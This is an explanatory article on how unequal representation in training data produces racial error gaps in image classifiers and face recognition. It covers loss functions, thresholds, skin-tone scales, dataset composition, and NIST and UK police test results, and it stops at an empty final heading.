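# How Skewed Training Data Produces Racially Biased Image Classifiers

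## How image classifiers are trained and how their errors are counted

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cat", "melanoma" or "woman". Face recognition systems are a related technology that compares photographs of faces to identify people. Nearly all current systems of both kinds are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set using example images rather than rules written by a programmer. Many of these systems make more errors on people with darker skin or people from particular racial groups. The usual explanation is that a group that supplies few of the training images has little influence on the measure of error that training reduces.

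A system with such a gap is biased in the narrow sense that its error rates differ between groups, whether or not anyone intended it. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) likewise allow in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* that bias can arise without explicit intent or flawed design. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms, recommends "demographic differential" as a more precise term because "bias" already has several meanings in statistics, sociology and engineering.

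### From a picture to a label

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers for red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The first layer of a network multiplies these numbers by its weights and adds up the products, usually followed by a simple step such as setting negative sums to zero. The next layer does the same to the results with its own weights. After dozens of layers, the output is a much shorter list of numbers called the embedding. In a well-trained network, similar images have embeddings that lie close together. A small final layer, the classification head, turns the embedding into one score per label and rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

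Engineers often separate the head from the rest of the network. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) wanted to sort face photographs by skin type using only a modest number of hand-labelled examples. In one version, they took the 2,048 numbers that ResNet-50, a widely used image network, computes for each face, appended some measurements of skin colour, and trained a new head on the combined data.

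Which images count as similar in an embedding depends on the task the network was trained to do. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, trained a network to assign each face one of ten skin tones, and the faces ended up ordered by tone in its embedding. This order is useful for naming a tone but would be poor for telling apart two people of the same tone, since their faces could end up side by side.

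### The average loss and its gradient

A new network starts with random weights and produces worthless labels. Training improves them by means of a loss, a number that penalises each wrong or hesitant prediction. The common choice for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If it gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11; at 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. For n training images and weights w, the average loss is

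L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓₙ(w)],

where ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on image i.

The gradient of L is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the average loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new w = old w − η × gradient of L,

where η (eta) is a small step size. If the slope for some weight is +0.4 and η is 0.01, that weight falls by 0.004. The computer then works out the slopes afresh and takes another step, and it may repeat this hundreds of thousands of times. To save time it usually estimates the gradient from a random batch of images at each step, not from the whole collection.

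Because L is an average, the gradient used to adjust the weights is the average of the gradients for the individual images. In a collection of a million photographs, each photograph's gradient is divided by a million. An image's gradient also shrinks as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct label, so late in training most of the total comes from images the network still gets wrong. The formula doesn't include who is pictured, so a thousand poorly classified images raise L by the same amount whether they show a thousand unrelated people or all come from one group.

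A low average loss on the training images does not guarantee accuracy on new ones, so testers count errors on images that they kept out of training. For faces, they must keep all photographs of the people in the test out of training. Matias and colleagues point out that a network can otherwise memorise the geometry of a face, or the background of a photo session, and use it to classify another picture of the same person correctly. They attribute accuracies of 99% in earlier work on skin-tone classification to this leakage.

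### Three tasks, and what counts as an error in each

In attribute classification, the system takes one photograph and predicts a property of the person, such as "woman" with probability 0.8. An error is a prediction that doesn't match the reference label, which is often a human judgement. Lafargue and colleagues, for example, used the majority vote of three annotators, who could choose only between man and woman. The error rate is the share of photographs with a mismatch, and it can be low overall even when it is high for one group. Suppose a gender classifier mislabels 10 of 1,000 lighter-skinned faces and 10 of 50 darker-skinned faces. Its overall error rate is 1.9%, but the rates for the two groups are 1% and 20%.

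Verification is the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. At an airport gate, for example, a traveller looks into a camera, and the system compares the new picture with the one in the passport. It computes an embedding for each and then a similarity score, which is high when the embeddings lie close together. If the score reaches a fixed value called the decision threshold, the gate opens.

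Identification, or search, compares one photograph with a database. A camera at a football stadium might check each visitor against a watchlist of several thousand people and report anyone whose score reaches the threshold. Police investigators often search without a threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, and a person reviews them.

NIST complains that press coverage confuses face "analysis", which includes guessing age or gender, with face recognition. The distinction matters for evidence of racial bias because a high error rate in guessing gender does not show that a system mistakes one person for another.

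### False matches, false non-matches and the threshold

Verification systems make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people in which the score reaches the threshold, so the system wrongly accepts them as one person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of one person in which the score is below the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. NIST measures false matches on pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth, because a test full of easy pairs, such as a young man and an old woman, would make any algorithm look safer than it is.

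An operator normally sets one threshold for everybody. NIST explains that a system usually cannot reconfigure itself according to who is in the photo. If similarity scores run higher in one group than in another, a single threshold produces different error rates for each group. In a hypothetical example, two groups have scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.10. In group A, scores average 0.10 for photos of different people and 0.75 for photos of the same person. In group B, the averages are 0.20 and 0.80.

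| Threshold | Group | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A | 1 in 31,600 | 0.6% |
| 0.50 | B | 1 in 740 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | A | 1 in 3.5 million | 6.7% |
| 0.60 | B | 1 in 31,600 | 2.3% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the system falsely matches strangers in group B about 43 times as often as strangers in group A, although their average score is only 0.10 higher. The difference is so large because false matches come from the thin upper tail of the curve, where a small shift greatly changes the count. But group B has the lower false non-match rate, so which group the system serves worse depends on which error is counted. Raising the threshold to 0.60 gives group B the false match rate that group A had at 0.50, but in both groups the system then fails far more often to match two photos of the same person.

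NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that real algorithms show shifts of this kind even with good photographs, and it lists under-representation in the training images as one possible cause. False non-matches depend far more on image quality.

Even a very small false match rate matters in a search, because one search involves many comparisons. NIST gives an example with a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between the sexes. A woman who is not in the database has about a 20% chance of matching somebody in it (18% by the exact formula), and a man who is not in it has a 0.8% chance. A thousand such searches for each sex would produce roughly 200 false matches for women and 8 for men. The calculation assumes that the algorithm runs a search as a series of independent one-to-one comparisons. Many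 algorithms do, but some adjust their scores to the database or use a faster index, and testers have to measure those separately.

The harm an error does depends on how the system is used. After a false non-match at a gate, the traveller has to try again or walk to the staffed desk. A false match against a stadium watchlist can lead to a bystander being removed or detained.

### Skin tone is not race

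Comparing error rates between groups requires assigning each person to a group. Skin tone is a physical property that cameras record imperfectly, while race is a social category. Mucher and colleagues note that race has no scientific definition and that people in different parts of the world perceive and assign it differently. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) adds that social categories change over time, so that people move between groups and some groups disappear, and that a set of categories may not cover the range of physical variation in faces. In *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk stresses that skin tone also varies widely within a single census category.

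Studies get their racial labels from very different sources. Howard and colleagues asked participants their race. Mucher and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the apparent race of each face. NIST has no ethnicity records for its photographs, so it uses country of birth instead, choosing countries with little recent migration between continents. "West African" in a NIST result therefore means born in Nigeria, Ghana or a neighbouring country, and is not interchangeable with "Black" in an American study.

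Many computer-vision studies conflate race and skin tone, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Some researchers have used skin tone as the more objective measure, but this has not always helped much. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) found a range of untested scales and unclear labelling procedures in such work.

### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The most widely used skin scale began as a medical questionnaire that the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick designed in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet light for patients with white skin. It originally had four types, from skin that always burns and never tans to skin that burns little and tans well. Types V and VI, for brown and black skin, came later. *Fitzpatrick skin photype* (2022), from Australia's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA, sets out a version that awards points for eye, hair and unexposed skin colour,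 for freckles, and for how the skin reacts to the sun.

The scale thus records skin's likely response to sunlight, and colour only loosely. The dermatology article *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color* (2026) objects that types IV to VI group together very varied populations. This makes errors on darker skin harder to study. Computer-vision researchers have added another problem by having raters assign the types from photographs, without any questions about sunburn. Howard and colleagues say the result is "almost certainly not" the Fitzpatrick type that doctors mean.

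They also tested the questionnaire by measuring the facial skin of 345 people, 181 of them Black and 164 White, with a calibrated colour meter at a US government-affiliated laboratory. Self-reported Fitzpatrick type accounted for 48% of the variation in measured lightness, while race alone, with just two categories, accounted for 72%. The difference might well be smaller in a sample with more than two racial groups, but this is a poor result for a scale that so many studies use to measure skin colour.

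Monk's own scale, which Google released for general use in 2022, does not use the questions. A rater instead picks the closest of ten colour swatches, which range from very light to very dark. Monk told Simon in *Lives saved by sociologist's fix for skin tone bias* that he chose ten because people cannot apply a longer scale consistently. Monk and researchers at Google surveyed 2,214 people in the United States, who found his scale more inclusive than the Fitzpatrick scale and about as representative as a cosmetics range of forty tones.

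Raters using the Monk scale agree approximately but seldom exactly. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) collected ratings from five countries for photographs of 19 people, and the median rating fell within one step of Monk's own label for 18 of them. Ratings still differed systematically by region. In a smaller trial, professional photographers in India tended to place one person between tones 3 and 5, while those in the United States tended to place the same person between 5 and 7. When Matias and colleagues had independent annotators label the same people, the annotators chose the identical tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone 88% of the time. Lafargue and colleagues prefer the Fitzpatrick scale partly because the Monk scale's many shades make it hard to separate groups, but they had to merge Fitzpatrick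 types III and IV because their own annotators could hardly tell them apart.

Neither scale measures the shape of a face or corrects for lighting. Matias and colleagues warn that a person with tone 10 can look like tone 3 under strong light. Howard and colleagues found that measured lightness varied by about 38 units across ordinary photographs of one person taken with different cameras on different days. This was about three times the 13-unit difference between the averages for Black and White participants. When photographs were taken with a single camera against a neutral grey background and corrected for the background's brightness, their lightness measurements correlated strongly with the colour meter's readings (0.92).

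Such noise can change the apparent cause of a racial gap. In a simulation, Howard and colleagues generated face-matching scores that depended on skin lightness, age and gender, but not on race. They used a standard statistical procedure to select the variables that explained the scores. When lightness was measured with the colour meter, the procedure selected lightness in 97.2% of runs and race in 16.5%. When lightness was taken from the uncontrolled photographs, it selected race in 99.6% of runs and lightness in 29.2%. A study that estimates skin tone from ordinary photographs can therefore attribute an effect of skin tone to race.

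## What it means for training data to be skewed

Training skew is the unequal representation of groups in training data, whether in the number of people, the number of images or the variety of images. The simplest measure of it is the group share, p, which is the fraction of training examples that come from the minority group. If 50,000 photographs in a collection of a million show Black people, p is 0.05 for that group. "Minority" here refers only to a group's share of the collection, so a group can be most of a country's population and still be a minority in the training data.

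### People, images and variety

Face recognition datasets usually hold several photographs of each person, so a group has one share of the people and another share of the images. If a group has N people with an average of m images each, in a collection of n images, then

p = (N × m) / n.

A group's share of the people in a dataset can differ widely from its share of the images. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, assembled a test set from VGGFace2, a large collection of photographs from the web. Asian women are 3.3% of the test set's 8,321 people but 11% of its images, because it has about 70 images of each of them. White men, with fewer than 13 images each, are 44% of the people and 26% of the images.

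Extra photographs of one person help a network learn how a single face changes with angle and expression, but the network needs photographs of more people to learn how faces in the group differ from one another. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained networks to assign racial categories and similarly found that the number of people in the training set mattered much more than the number of images for whether the categories carried over to other datasets.

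Two groups with equal numbers of people and images can still differ in how varied those images are. One group's photographs might be mostly studio portraits while another's come from streets, parties and sports grounds. BUPT-Balancedface, a training set, has 7,000 people in each of four racial categories. But according to *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), it has 16% fewer images of Indians than of Caucasians, and the size of the face within the picture also varies by race. Wu and Bowyer found that this set and two "balanced" test sets did not control for head pose or lighting, and that average brightness ranged from below 10 to above 220 out of a maximum of 255.

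A wide range of poses in a training set is useful if every group has it. Differences in photo conditions between groups in a test set can produce an accuracy gap on their own, for example if one group has more badly lit photographs. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) therefore treats face brightness as a separate factor to balance when comparing African American and Caucasian faces.

Using artificial faces does not automatically remove the skew. *SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) used a generator trained on real photographs to produce faces in nearly equal numbers for each race, age group and gender. For combinations that were rare in the real photographs, the generator produced more faces that closely resembled one another, and the researchers had to discard many of them.

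Association skew arises when a label appears with one group more often than with others, and it can exist even when the groups have equal shares of the data. Suppose a collection has 1,000 captioned photographs of each of two groups, and the word "criminal" appears in 10 captions for the first group and 30 for the second. Each group makes up half the photographs, but the second group makes up 75% of those captioned with that word.

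### Equal shares, the population or the people a system meets

Whether a share of 10% is too small depends on the standard used. *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2019) presents two training sets, each built to a different standard. BUPT-Balancedface has the same number of people in each of its four categories. BUPT-Globalface, which has 2 million images of 38,000 celebrities, roughly follows the racial make-up of the world's population.

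By either standard, the training sets then in common use were heavily skewed. Wang and Deng estimated that East Asia and India contributed 8% of the data but have 44% of the world's people. Their main source, MS-Celeb-1M, covered the top 100,000 names on a list of a million celebrities, but it had only about 2,000 Indians and 5,000 Asians they could use. To correct the skew, they had to download more images. The two standards would give different results for small populations, since a set that matched the world exactly would have almost no images of Inuit, for example.

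A third standard is the population on which the system will be used. *Diversity in Faces*, an IBM study (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), argues that high accuracy on a narrow dataset does not readily carry over to real use, where faces vary more. By this standard, the same dataset could be adequate for an airport in Oslo but badly skewed for one in Lagos.

Training uses none of these standards, because the loss is averaged over only the images in the collection. A group's share of those images affects what the network learns, whichever standard people use to judge whether the collection is objectionable.

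### The composition of widely used datasets

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that commercial gender classifiers mislabelled up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. They also used the Fitzpatrick skin-type scale to classify the people in two public test sets, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Merler and colleagues then tabulated eight more sets. The lighter-skinned share was above 80% in six of them, and the most even, at 53.6%, was the set that Buolamwini and Gebru had designed for balance. But the counts defined "lighter" in different ways, so small differences between the sets mean little.

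A skewed benchmark can hide a network's errors on smaller groups, because overall accuracy mostly reflects the largest group. It cannot cause those errors, since the network does not learn from it, so the makeup of training sets is more relevant to explaining them. CASIA-WebFace, with half a million images, is 85% Caucasian according to *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (2018). *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022) reports that MS1MV3, with about 5 million images, is 76.3% Caucasian, 14.5% African, 6.6% Asian and 2.6% Indian.

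Counts from 2025 and 2026 are similar. Karpukhin and colleagues ran an automatic race classifier on five standard face recognition benchmarks and found that White faces made up between 62.7% and 88.0% of the pairs. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) had one person label perceived ethnicity in about half of WIDER FACE, a standard dataset for programs that locate faces in pictures, and found that White people accounted for 71%.

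In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined about 400 million captioned images from the web. Their classifier labelled nearly 200 million people and classified about 28% of them as White, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest racial category. It marked more than half as unclear, so most of the people it assigned a race were classified as White.

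| Dataset | Category counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | Lighter skin | 79.6% | Buolamwini and Gebru |
| Adience | Lighter skin | 86.2% | Buolamwini and Gebru |
| LFW | Lighter skin | 81.2% | Merler and colleagues |
| IJB-C | Lighter skin | 82.0% | Merler and colleagues |
| PubFig | Lighter skin | 82.0% | Merler and colleagues |
| CelebA | Lighter skin | 85.8% | Merler and colleagues |
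| UTKFace | Lighter skin | 64.4% | Merler and colleagues |
| AgeDB | Lighter skin | 94.6% | Merler and colleagues |
| IMDB-Face | Lighter skin | 88.0% | Merler and colleagues |
| CASIA-WebFace | Caucasian | 85% | *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* |
| Five benchmarks, 2026 count | White | 62.7–88.0% | Karpukhin and colleagues |
| WIDER FACE (about half) | White | 71% | Moussi and colleagues |

There is little sign that commonly used datasets have become less skewed. One reason is that researchers keep using old collections, and newer ones are not reliably less skewed. Karpukhin and colleagues scored several collections on their distance from equal shares of race, age and gender, where zero means equal. FFHQ, a popular set of face photographs, scored 0.449, and the newer CosmicMan-HQ scored 0.576. Their own artificial set scored 0.048.

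Matias and colleagues measured skin tone instead, by running their classifier on CelebA, VGGFace2 and other widely used datasets. None had a substantial share of tones 6 to 10, the darker half of the Monk scale, not even FairFace and FACET, which were designed for fairness research. The classifier is too imprecise to give exact shares, since it chose the right tone for only 27% of the faces in FACET and came within one tone for 70%. But errors of one tone are unlikely to explain why half the scale is nearly absent.

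WebFace42M, with 42.5 million images of 2 million people, may be an exception. *LVFace* (2025) describes the dataset's mix of Caucasian, Asian and African faces as balanced but gives no percentages. None of these counts include commercial developers' private collections, which could be more or less skewed.

### Skin colour has a second dimension

The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales both run from light to dark. Two people at the same point on either scale can have visibly different skin, one redder and the other yellower. *Beyond Skin Tone*, a Sony study by Thong, Joniak and Xiang, measured this difference with the hue angle.

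The calculation starts by converting a photograph's pixels to a colour system called CIELAB, which describes each colour with three numbers. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. A positive a\* means red and a negative one green, while a positive b\* means yellow and a negative one blue. The hue angle is

h\* = arctan(b\* / a\*).

The hue angle of skin, h\*, lies between 0° (red) and 90° (yellow). Thong and colleagues counted skin as light when its lightness, L\*, was above 60 and as yellow when h\* was above 55°. Two faces with a lightness of 65 would therefore both count as light, but one with a\* = 18 and b\* = 15 has a hue angle of about 40° and counts as red, while one with a\* = 10 and b\* = 18 has a hue angle of about 61° and counts as yellow.

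They applied these cut-offs to two collections of face photographs, CelebAMask-HQ with 30,000 images and FFHQ with 70,000.

| Apparent skin colour | CelebAMask-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Light and red | 46.95% | 52.82% |
| Light and yellow | 27.48% | 13.44% |
| Dark and red | 19.28% | 29.06% |
| Dark and yellow | 6.29% | 4.68% |

An audit of lightness alone would show that a third of FFHQ has dark skin, but not that only about one in seven of those faces is yellowish. Such faces are scarce largely because dark skin and yellowish skin are each uncommon in the set, though their 4.68% share is also below the 6.1% expected if lightness and hue were unrelated. Thong and colleagues also note that Asian skin tends to grow darker and yellower with age, whereas Caucasian skin grows darker and redder. A light-to-dark scale would record the same change in both groups.

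Hue measured from a photograph, like lightness, depends partly on the lighting and the camera. These shares therefore describe the images a network receives, and describe the people in them only approximately.

### Datasets disagree about who belongs to a race

Khan and Fu tested whether four datasets made for fairness research assign faces to racial categories in the same way. All four use the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, or close equivalents. Khan and Fu trained one network on the labels of each dataset and then used it to label faces from the other three, where accuracy was 5% to 20% lower. The network trained on the BFW dataset, for instance, matched 90.3% of the labels in BFW but an average of 72.2% in the others.

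Networks trained on different datasets may disagree because the datasets contain different faces or because they use different rules for labelling them. To separate these causes, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a network on each third. In all but one dataset, the three networks agreed with one another more than networks trained on different whole datasets did, even though each had seen far fewer faces. This suggests that the datasets' labelling rules conflict.

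The four networks' agreement varied by category. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they averaged 0.78 for Black faces, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. High agreement on a category can hide disagreement about groups within it. In a small test with 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups, the networks agreed closely about Gambians (0.89) and Koreans (0.96), but much less about Ethiopians (0.58) and Filipinos (0.47). Khan and Fu concluded that the datasets define Black and Asian narrowly and contain few people outside those definitions. A dataset can therefore have a respectable share of Black faces and still lack whole populations within that category.

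Most composition figures report the share of White faces, but White was the least stable category. Karpukhin and colleagues and Wu and Bowyer both labelled faces with a classifier trained on FairFace, one of the four datasets, so their counts depend on how FairFace separates the categories. Human labellers also disagree. In the LAION-400M study, two people labelling the same images had an agreement of 0.65 and often differed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern. Such disagreement makes it unwise to rank two datasets that differ by a few points, but it is very unlikely to account for the gap between an 85% share and an equal one.

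### Crime words and the growth of LAION

Girrbach and colleagues measured association skew by comparing a group's share of the images whose captions contain certain words with its share of all images:

Δ = (share among images with the words) / (share among all images) − 1.

In the earlier example with the word "criminal", Δ for the second group is 0.75 / 0.50 − 1, or +50%. For 63 crime-related words in LAION-400M, Δ was +51% for Black people, +206% for Middle Eastern people and −22% for White people.

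*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) examined how dataset size affects such associations in models. The study tested CLIP models, which learn from captioned images to judge how well a sentence fits a picture. Some had trained on LAION-400M, and others of the same design had trained on a successor with 2 billion images. The test pictures were standardised portraits of 597 people with neutral expressions, all in the same grey T-shirt. For each portrait, the model had to choose among eight descriptions, including "human being", "criminal", "suspicious person" and the names of several apes.

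The widely quoted result is that the larger dataset raised "criminal" predictions for Black men by 65% in a large model and lowered them by 20% in a smaller one. These are percentage points:

| Model | Black men, 400 million | Black men, 2 billion | White men, 400 million | White men, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 12.4% | 77.4% | 8.1% | 61.3% |
| ViT-B-32 (small) | 99.5% | 79.6% | 89.3% | 33.3% |
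| ViT-B-16 (small) | 89.0% | 49.5% | 62.6% | 26.9% |

Whether the rate rose or fell is a poor guide to racial bias here. In the large model, the rate rose steeply for White men too, and the gap between Black and White men widened from 4 to 16 points. In ViT-B-32, the rate for Black men fell, yet the gap widened much more, from 10 to 46 points. For Black men, the large model's average probability for "criminal" rose by 63 points while that for "suspicious person" fell by 65, so the model mostly moved from one derogatory label to another rather than from a neutral one.

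The study is at most suggestive evidence about association skew. Birhane and colleagues did not compare how often each group appears with crime words in the two datasets. The larger dataset also had a looser filter for how well captions fit their images, and the researchers acknowledge that other labels or sentence wording could have reversed the results. The models trained on the same 400 million images labeled between 12% and 99.5% of Black men as criminals, and the captions alone cannot explain that range.

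Girrbach and colleagues looked for a direct link between captions and model behaviour. For gender, how often a word occurred with images of women or men accounted for 60–70% of the variation in bias across words, in both CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. For race, their results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who were not White.

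## Measured accuracy gaps by skin tone and race

The best-known measurement of racial error in image classifiers comes from the same study that counted skin types in IJB-A and Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru also built their own test set, balanced by gender and skin type, from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They used it to test three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The worst program mislabelled 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none of the three mislabelled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

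The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested all three in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first audit did not cover, mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women. So the companies could greatly reduce the gap soon after it was published. An outside audit cannot show whether they did it by adding photographs of darker-skinned women, changing the training method or doing something else.

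Both audits concerned attribute classification, not face recognition, which NIST examined on a far larger scale.

### NIST's 2019 test of 189 algorithms

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had a record of race, so results for the other photographs are grouped by country of birth.

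False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality portraits from immigration applications, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. However, some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asians. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and rates were also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false matches than men, but sex had a smaller effect than race.

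False non-matches, in which an algorithm fails to recognise a person, followed a different pattern. On the mugshots, Black Americans had more false matches than White Americans, but these two groups had the lowest false non-match rates. Asians and American Indians had higher ones. On the border photographs, which are of poorer quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest false non-match rates.

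Many academic studies miss the larger of the two gaps because they choose a separate threshold for each group, so that every group has the same false match rate, and then report only false non-matches. In the earlier example of groups A and B, this method would make group B look worse on false non-matches and hide its 43-fold excess of false matches at a shared threshold of 0.50. Grother and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both errors for every group at the threshold the system actually uses.

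The gaps were common but not universal. NIST could detect no difference in false positives between groups for some highly accurate search algorithms. It also expects more accurate algorithms to have smaller gaps because they make fewer errors.

### NIST's current tables

NIST now publishes summary tables for one-to-one verification algorithms. For the false match table in the March 2025 edition, it set each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It then divided people into 50 groups, using five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, and listed the lowest and highest false match rates among them. Other columns compare regions directly. For example, the East African figure is an average over the ten combinations of age and sex, divided by the same average for Eastern Europe, so a difference in age between the two sets of travellers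 cannot produce it.

The table of false non-matches uses harder pictures. NIST compares medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks with good reference portraits, at a threshold that gives one false match in 100,000, and breaks the results down only by region of birth. Because the two tables use different photographs and thresholds, an algorithm's two gaps do not describe one installation and cannot meaningfully be added together.

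*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that in NIST's newer results, different algorithms had moved to the top by September 2026, but the gaps between groups had persisted. Better average accuracy has therefore not eliminated these gaps across the industry, although individual algorithms can come close to doing so.

### Police searches in the UK

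Police in the UK run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The database holds about 19 million photographs of people police have detained. Officers often submit pictures from security cameras or phones.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of that software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5. The laboratory searched about 180,000 custody photographs for matches to photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. The custody set had roughly 30,000 photographs of each sex in each of the categories Asian, Black and White. Equal numbers matter because a group with more faces in a database offers more chances for a false match.

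With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database, which left almost no room for a racial gap. The gap appeared in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that return at least one face above the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
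|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

The widely reported figure of 9.9% for Black women comes from the middle row. It is based on 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the 0.1% for White women and the 0.4% for Black men. The difference between Black women and Black men also makes skin tone alone an unlikely explanation.

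At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it found only 86.9% of the Black people who were in the database, compared with 91.3% of the White people and 97.9% of the Asian people. An operator who raises the threshold to protect Black women from false matches will therefore also miss more genuine matches, most often among Black people.

The Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower on the laboratory's photographs. Police had a reason to prefer a low threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained about a more accurate version because it produced fewer potential suspects, and that they succeeded in keeping the biased one.

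A false positive in such a search mainly harms the person whose old custody photograph comes up, not the unknown person in the submitted picture, so the laboratory also counted how often each group's faces came up wrongly. At a threshold of 0.70, if the submitted pictures show every group equally often, Black women make up 37% of the top-ranked wrong faces and White men 4%, although each group supplies a sixth of the database. If the submitted pictures instead follow the mix of people arrested in England and Wales, who are mostly White men, Black women make up 9% and White men 29%. In this calculation, whom police search for changes the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

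Grother and colleagues argue that an algorithm's false positive gap stops mattering when investigators apply no threshold, because every search then returns a fixed number of faces. The UK figures mostly support this, but some imbalance remains. With no threshold and equal numbers of submitted pictures, Black women make up 20% of the top-ranked wrong faces and White men 13%.

The test used clear photographs, while police often work with much worse ones. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so a search at a given threshold has many more chances to return a wrong match. The percentages are therefore a sound comparison between groups on the same material, but they do not measure how often a real search misleads the police.

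### An algorithm with no measured racial gap

The Home Office has chosen a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same photographs. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and returned no matches for people who were not, so there was no accuracy gap by race, sex or age.

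The laboratory then moved the threshold out of this range to force some errors. At a low threshold, where 5% of searches gave a false positive, false positive rates differed significantly by age but not by race. Cognitec's software had a large racial gap at an overall false positive rate of only 2.7%, so Idemia's better result is not just due to making fewer errors. At a very strict threshold, Idemia's correct matches did differ by race. The algorithm found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of White people and 92.5% of Black people.

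Zero errors in a sample of this size cannot exclude a small gap. If each of about 3,900 searches were independent, the true overall false positive rate could still be as high as 0.08%, and the actual limit is higher because many of the photographs show the same people. But the result counts against the idea that large racial gaps are unavoidable in face recognition. Part of the improvement may reflect the age of the older product. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since.

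A third algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, also did well in an earlier test by the laboratory. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the algorithm gave no false positives against 178,000 faces at thresholds of 0.64 or higher, and eight at thresholds between 0.60 and 0.62. Those eight showed no significant difference between groups, but they are too few to reveal any but a very large difference. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, told a parliamentary committee that such tests are "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

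### Large ratios and tiny rates

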